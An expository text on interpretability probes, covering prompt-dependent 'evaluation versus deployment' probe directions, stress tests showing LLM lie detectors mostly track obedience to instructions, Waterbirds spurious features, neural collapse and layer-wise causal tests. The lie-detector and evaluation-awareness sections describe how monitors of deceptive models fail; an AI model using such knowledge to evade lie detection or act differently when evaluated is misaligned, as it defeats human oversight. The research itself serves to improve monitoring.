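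*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured how much a probe direction depends on the prompt's wording. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as an evaluation and six ways to present it as ordinary use, and put the same task text in each. Each of the 36 pairs of wordings gave one difference-of-means direction per model. Two directions from the same pair, computed on different tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37, although all of them are supposed to represent the same concept.

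Noël then used the directions to score how well four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, separated a standard set of 400 prompts. Even with the evaluation wording held fixed, the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size ranged from −0.82 to +0.94, depending on the wording used to find the directions. Two published studies had disagreed about the sign of this correlation, and both results fall within this range.

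Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trend for a given pair of wordings was much the same on separate halves of the 400 prompts. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The models respond differently to different wordings, so averaging over many wordings would make comparisons between models more reliable, but testing more prompts would not help much.

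### Lie detectors that follow obedience

Similar confounds affect probes for lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) prompted three language models to play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as an ordinary assistant. Most existing probes separated these lies from the assistant's true answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, and every true answer followed the usual assistant instruction, so a probe could separate them by detecting which instruction the model was given.

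They therefore placed both answers after the same character instruction. The AUROC of one existing probe, which reads the model's activations at its reply to "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33. The AUROC of another, fitted to contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest, fell from 0.86 to 0.44.

A further test suggests that many of these probes track whether an answer follows instructions. The model was asked simple questions with a required answer format, such as "What is 7 + 6?" with the answer in square brackets. The experimenters supplied a correct answer in the wrong format, (13), and a wrong answer in the right format, [11]. All but one of the existing probes rated the wrong answer as more truthful in more than half of cases. The exception performed far below chance in other tests.

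Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts, including questions where the model was instructed to give the wrong answer. On those questions, the true answer is improbable and violates the instructions. The probe had an AUROC of 0.98 when both answers followed the character instruction. This result is more informative than its perfect score on the obedience test, because the probe's training data already separated truth from obedience but contained none of the characters.

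Crossing can remove only the confounds that somebody has thought of. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two other confound tests, but its AUROC was 0.17 when both answers followed the same character instruction.

### A readable bird and an output that follows the background

The opposite error is to assume that a model uses the intended feature because its activations separate the classes on that feature. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced Waterbirds, the benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, to study models whose output follows a different feature. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), waterbirds are seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, and the backgrounds show either oceans and lakes or forests. *Mind the GAP* (2024)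 gives the numbers of training images:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these images right but misclassify every bird in an unusual place. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

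In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the usual way. Its average accuracy was 98.1%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, but its worst-group accuracy was 74.9%.

They then asked whether such networks had failed to learn about birds. In a related experiment, a network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the same birds against plain grey. For a network whose training images never showed a bird in an unusual place, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%, so the other two recognised birds almost as well, but their output followed the background when there was one.

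Kirichenko and colleagues corrected this by replacing only the last layer with a logistic regression. They fitted it to the activations from the rest of the network, using equal numbers of images from the four groups. The smallest group in the validation set has 133 images, so each fit used 532. They averaged the weights from ten fits, and worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%.

The new last layer is a linear probe fitted on crossed data. The old one was a linear classifier on the same activations, but its training data had the same 95% correlation as the middle row of the table for Fisher's direction. Average accuracy fell to 94.2% because the background helps classify birds when 95% of them are in their usual place.

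The ResNet-50 may have represented birds so well because it was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before it was trained on Waterbirds. Kirichenko's group also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When both halves always agreed with the label, the networks relied on the top digit and got every image in the worst group wrong. A new last layer could still classify the bottom half when it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but did much less well when it showed a photograph of a car or truck.

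### Penalising reliance on the background

Retraining the last layer requires labelled images in which the bird and background don't match. The version of Waterbirds that Fel and colleagues used has no such images, and training all of DINOv2's layers on it in the ordinary way gave a worst-group accuracy of only 51.6%.

They supplied the missing information as a direction, which they computed by pasting 64 other birds onto both land and water backgrounds and averaging the change in activation from land to water. This matched design needs no labels for the birds, and each bird's own contribution to the activation cancels if it is the same on both backgrounds. In the confounded training data, the difference in activation between water and land images also reflects the difference between waterbirds and landbirds, so a penalty along that difference would also discourage the network from using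 the bird.

During training, they penalised reliance on the background direction $v$. The simplest version uses the squared derivative, as Pahde and colleagues did to repair networks, so the total loss is

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\nabla s(h)\cdot v)^2\right]$$

where $s$ is the score the later layers compute from the activation $h$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the simple model of property and format, a strong penalty along the format direction would turn the fitted direction from (1, 3) to (1, 0). The error on mismatched items would fall from 99.4% to 15.9%, and the error on matched ones would rise from 0.1% to 15.9%.

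On Waterbirds, several versions of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7% when applied to the final activation, but they affected the background information differently. With the gradient penalty above, the original background direction still had an AUROC near 1, so the background was still readable even though the network had largely stopped using it.

Another version multiplies the gradient by the activation's position along $v$. The network can then reduce the penalty either by making the later layers ignore the background or by making the earlier layers stop encoding it. In this experiment, even a nonlinear probe could no longer read the background. When Fel and colleagues kept DINOv2's weights fixed and trained only the readout, the earlier layers couldn't adapt, and the background stayed as readable as before with all seven versions of the penalty.

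Trainable layers can also shift the background information to a different direction, which a fixed penalty doesn't affect. The experimenters therefore recalculated $v$ every 100 training steps. In a run with updates every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95% after the first update and stayed there. With updates every 5,000 steps, the network's reliance on the background increased again between updates.

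The difference of means worked better for this purpose than the probes tested, and Fisher's direction did worse than even a logistic regression probe. With a nonlinear readout, a direction that gave slightly more weight to variance than the difference of means does was about 1.5 points better. Other directions can therefore do better, but the difference of means is easier to compute.

### Which predictive feature a network comes to use

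It isn't obvious why a network should favour the background when the bird also predicts the label. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied this question with artificial images in which they controlled an object's shape, texture and colour. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour was much easier to decode from the trained network, and when shape and texture both did, shape was easier. In untrained networks, too, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Training sometimes made the less favoured feature harder to decode, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

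A network can also rely more on an easy feature than on a more reliable one. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used lists of 32 zeros and ones as inputs. The first half of each list encoded an easy feature, which a weighted sum can read, and the second half encoded a difficult one that requires an exclusive-or, which no weighted sum can compute. The difficult feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did.

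To measure reliance, they tested the network on data where one of the features no longer predicted the label. The network relied on the difficult feature when the easy one predicted the label poorly, but it preferred the easy feature even when that feature was right only 80% of the time.

This is probably because the gradient of the logistic loss at zero weights depends only on the differences between class averages. A feature with a large difference therefore gets weight first and removes much of the error, leaving less for other features to correct. An exclusive-or feature has no such difference in the raw inputs, so the network has to create one in its hidden layers before the last layer can use it.

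Hermann and Lampinen's results for unused features are less encouraging than those from Waterbirds. They could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but they could decode the difficult one reliably only when the network was using it. Nonlinear decoders did little better. Retraining the last layer would not have recovered the difficult feature. Retraining worked on Waterbirds because the earlier layers already represented the birds well. Before trying it on another network, one can check for this by fitting a probe on crossed data.

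## Class separation from layer to layer

To follow how classes come apart on the way to a network's last layer, researchers compute a ratio like Fisher's at every layer.

### The law of data separation

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, combined Fisher's two scatter matrices into a single number, which they call separation fuzziness:

$$D = \mathrm{Tr}\left(S_W S_B^{+}\right)$$

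The between-class scatter $S_B$ usually has no inverse, so He and Su use the pseudoinverse $S_B^+$, which inverts $S_B$ only within the space spanned by the differences between class averages. $D$ has the within-class scatter in the numerator, where Fisher's criterion has the between-class scatter, so a lower $D$ means better separation.

He and Su trained fully connected networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. On the training images, $D$ fell by roughly the same factor at each layer:

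$$D_l \approx \rho^{\,l} D_0$$

In nine networks, the logarithm of $D$ fell almost linearly with the layer number, with correlations between −0.997 and −1.000. In one 20-layer network, each layer multiplied $D$ by about $\rho = 0.818$, so $D$ halved about every three and a half layers. By the last hidden layer, $D$ was about 2% of its value for the raw images.

This pattern comes from training. In an untrained network $D$ can rise with depth, and early in training the lower layers improve faster than the upper ones. He and Su also found the pattern in several convolutional image classifiers, and in residual networks when they counted blocks of layers instead of single layers. It didn't appear without batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit's values across a batch of inputs, and it didn't seem to hold in the language model BERT. "Law" is therefore a strong word for a pattern seen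 in certain image classifiers. More layers also don't always separate the classes better, since the 20-layer networks ended with a higher $D$ than the 8-layer ones.

### A falling ratio without a better probe

For two equally common classes, the definition reduces to

$$D = \frac{4\,\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta}{(\delta^\top\delta)^2}$$

which is 4 divided by Fisher's squared ratio along the difference of means. That direction may be much worse than the best one. In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.8, $D$ is 4. Suppose a layer replaces $x_1$ with $x_1 - 0.8x_2$ and leaves $x_2$ alone. $D$ drops to 1.44, but a linear probe has an error of 20.2% both before and after, because it could already do this subtraction itself.

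The same thing can happen throughout a network. In *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied networks with no nonlinear units. Every activation is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so with enough data no linear probe on a later layer can beat the best one on the raw input. Yet in their theory the ratio of total within-class to total between-class variance falls by the same factor at each layer. In wide networks, the overall fall depends on depth and width only through the ratio of depth to width. The derivation assumes that the classes, and the items within each class, are statistically interchangeable. In networks they trained on sampled data, the variance ratio fell more slowly in the first layers, then followed the predicted factor.

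A falling ratio therefore means that class differences account for a growing share of the variation in the activations. Testing whether the class has also become easier to read requires a separate measurement with a probe.

### Neural collapse

Training can push this process close to its limit. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image classifier on seven datasets and kept going long after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. They observed four changes in the activations that feed the output layer, and in the output layer itself:

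- The activations of each class gather at their class average, so that $D$ approaches zero.
- The class averages end up equally far from the overall average and at equal angles to one another. With $C$ classes the cosine of each angle is $-1/(C-1)$, which gives 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. No arrangement with equal angles spreads them wider.
- The output weights for each class point along that class's average.
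- The network picks the class whose average is nearest to the activation.

The last two follow from the first two. If the activations are fixed and the loss is squared error, the best output weights are

$$W = \tfrac1C M^\top \Sigma_T^{+}$$

where the columns of $M$ are the class averages measured from the overall average, and $\Sigma_T$ is the total covariance. Papyan and colleagues point out that this is Fisher's discriminant with the total covariance in place of the within-class one. Once the within-class variation is gone, $\Sigma_T$ equals $\frac1C MM^\top$ and $W$ becomes the pseudoinverse of $M$. For averages with equal lengths and equal angles, that is just a multiple of $M^\top$, so each class's weights are proportional to its average. Since the averages are also equally long, the highest score always goes to the nearest one.

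In practice a little within-class variation remains. It still affects Fisher's rule unless the penalty is large, and its covariance may be hard to estimate. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, summarised the correlations between units separately for two random halves of each class. In the last hidden layer of their fully connected networks, the summaries for the two halves differed 14 to 242 times as much after training as before. Part of this increase came from units that output zero for an entire class, but on three of the four datasets most of it remained after correcting for these units.

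### Conditions for collapse, and language models

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list the usual conditions for collapse. The number of classes should be at most one more than the number of entries in the activation, the classes should be equally common, similar inputs should not have different labels, and training should continue after the error reaches zero. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, prove that the best solutions for deep ResNets and transformers trained with a penalty on large weights are close to collapsed, and get closer as depth increases. The theorem does not guarantee that training finds these solutions.

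Researchers disagree about whether collapse also occurs on inputs the network wasn't trained on. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) cites one study that found collapse only on training data and another that found it on test data and even on new classes. Researchers interviewed in AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022) reported that test data do collapse, but much more slowly. A plot of training activations can therefore look much cleaner than the same plot for new inputs. Yang and colleagues also mention an experiment with random labels as support for the view that collapse depends on the labels alone.

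Language models meet none of the four conditions. Each possible next token is a class, and the models that Wu and Papyan trained on simple children's stories had 29,233 classes but at most 1,024 entries per activation. Over half of the text sequences begin "Once upon a time", and only about three quarters of those continue with a comma, so identical inputs have different labels. Larger models and longer training reduced the variation within classes and brought the models' choices closer to the nearest-average rule, but the output weights did not come to align with the class averages as the models grew.

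*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports measurements from 14 pretrained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Abrahao grouped activations near the end of each model by the token that came next. In 13 of the models, 79–91% of the variance was among contexts with the same next token, and in the other it was 69%.

This variation can't vanish, because the same word can follow texts that need different predictions. Suppose "cat" should have a 90% probability and "dog" 10% after one text, and the reverse after another. Both words sometimes follow each text, so the "cat" class contains activations from both texts. But the "cat" score minus the "dog" score has to be 2.2 after the first text and −2.2 after the second, and a single activation can't produce both differences. Abrahao proves a lower bound on the necessary spread for pairs of tokens. The measured spread was typically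 21 times the bound, so the bound rules out complete collapse but doesn't explain how large the variation is.

### The verdict without its grounds

In a collapsed layer, almost any projection separates the classes. Suppose two class averages are 100 standard deviations apart in an activation with 400 entries, and the variation within classes is the same in every direction. A random direction typically puts them about 5 standard deviations apart, which gives an error of 0.6%. A clean plot of such a layer therefore doesn't show that the projection method is good.

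It also doesn't show how the network reached its answer. Two bird classifiers could be trained on images in which the background always matches the bird, with one relying on the bird and the other on the background. If both collapse, each maps the training images to one tight cluster of waterbirds and one of landbirds, and the two plots are the same apart from rotation and scale. The features that would distinguish the classifiers varied in the earlier layers, but in the last layer they hardly vary within each class.

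A linear probe can separate classes even when the differences between their activations are very small. Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on the five labels. Its activations collapsed into five clusters, but each contained two smaller ones, one for each original class. Yang and colleagues recovered the smaller clusters with an unsupervised clustering method and trained a linear probe on the recovered clusters. The probe was over 93% accurate on the original ten-class test set, about as accurate as the same network trained with all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

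The network may not base its decision on the leftover variation. In a collapsed network, the output weights point along the class averages, so moving an activation perpendicular to all of these averages leaves every score unchanged. A probe may still predict "dog" accurately from such a direction, even though nothing after that layer responds to it.

### A network that counts

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared, layer by layer, what a probe can decode with what affects the model's answer. Their model, the vision transformer ViT-B/32, cuts an image into square patches and keeps one activation, or token, for each. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the others, and the output layer computes the answer from it. The model has 12 layers and 768 entries per token. They trained it to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten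 per image, until it got every training and test image right.

Their interchange interventions used pairs of images that were identical except that one was missing one or more objects. In the simplest pair, one image contained a square and a rectangle and the other only the square. They copied single tokens from one image's run to the other's and checked whether the answer switched between 1 and 2. They also fitted linear probes to predict the count from a randomly chosen object token or from the CLS token.

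| Token | Layers where copying it changed the answer | Layers where a probe read the count with over 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Object present in only one image | Early | Final |
| Object present in both images | Middle | Final |
| CLS | Final | Middle and final |

The second row shows a surprising result: swapping the square's token in the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. The square is in the same place in both images, so the swap shouldn't have mattered unless the token also contained information about the rest of the image. Yet probes could decode the count only weakly from object tokens in those layers. They decoded it well in the final layers, where copying an object token had no effect.

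Huang and Chang suggest that attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, is still transferring the count to the CLS token in the middle layers. If so, later layers would overwrite a CLS token copied too early, and an object token copied after the transfer would come too late to affect the count. They call this account preliminary.

The model's architecture explains part of the mismatch. The output layer reads only CLS, so an object token can't affect the answer after the last exchange between tokens. But in one pair, where one input had four objects and the other had one, copying the shared rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2 in the seventh to ninth layers and no longer worked by the tenth, even though later layers could still have passed the information on.

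The weak probes are harder to interpret. With only 750 training images for a ten-way probe on 768 entries, some of the low accuracy may be due to too few samples. A probe's output also has to match the exact count, while a vague signal for "more than one" is enough to change a 1 to a 2. The rectangle's token seemed to hold only a vague signal, because copying it never produced the full count of 4. Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images, all on a single trained network.

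### Choosing a layer and a position

Choosing the layer where a probe on object tokens was most accurate would have led to the final layers of this network, where those tokens had no effect. A better first step for studying what the answer depends on is to copy whole activations between matched inputs, one layer and one position at a time. This narrows the search to places where later layers respond to a difference between the inputs. If copying one position does nothing, it is worth copying several together, because they may hold the same information.

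To find what a decision is based on, an analyst can fit a second probe at each layer to predict the model's output. Where that probe does poorly, a successful probe for an input feature is unlikely to be detecting the output. In later layers, the analyst can hold the output constant instead. For example, a background probe fitted only to images that the network classified as waterbirds can't succeed by detecting the "waterbird" classification, since all the images share it.

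Held-out accuracy is a reasonable way to choose the layer for a detector, but a detector built on a late layer may mostly repeat the model's own classification. If a detector for harmful requests has to catch those that the model misclassifies as harmless, the validation data must include such requests, and an earlier layer may well do better on them.
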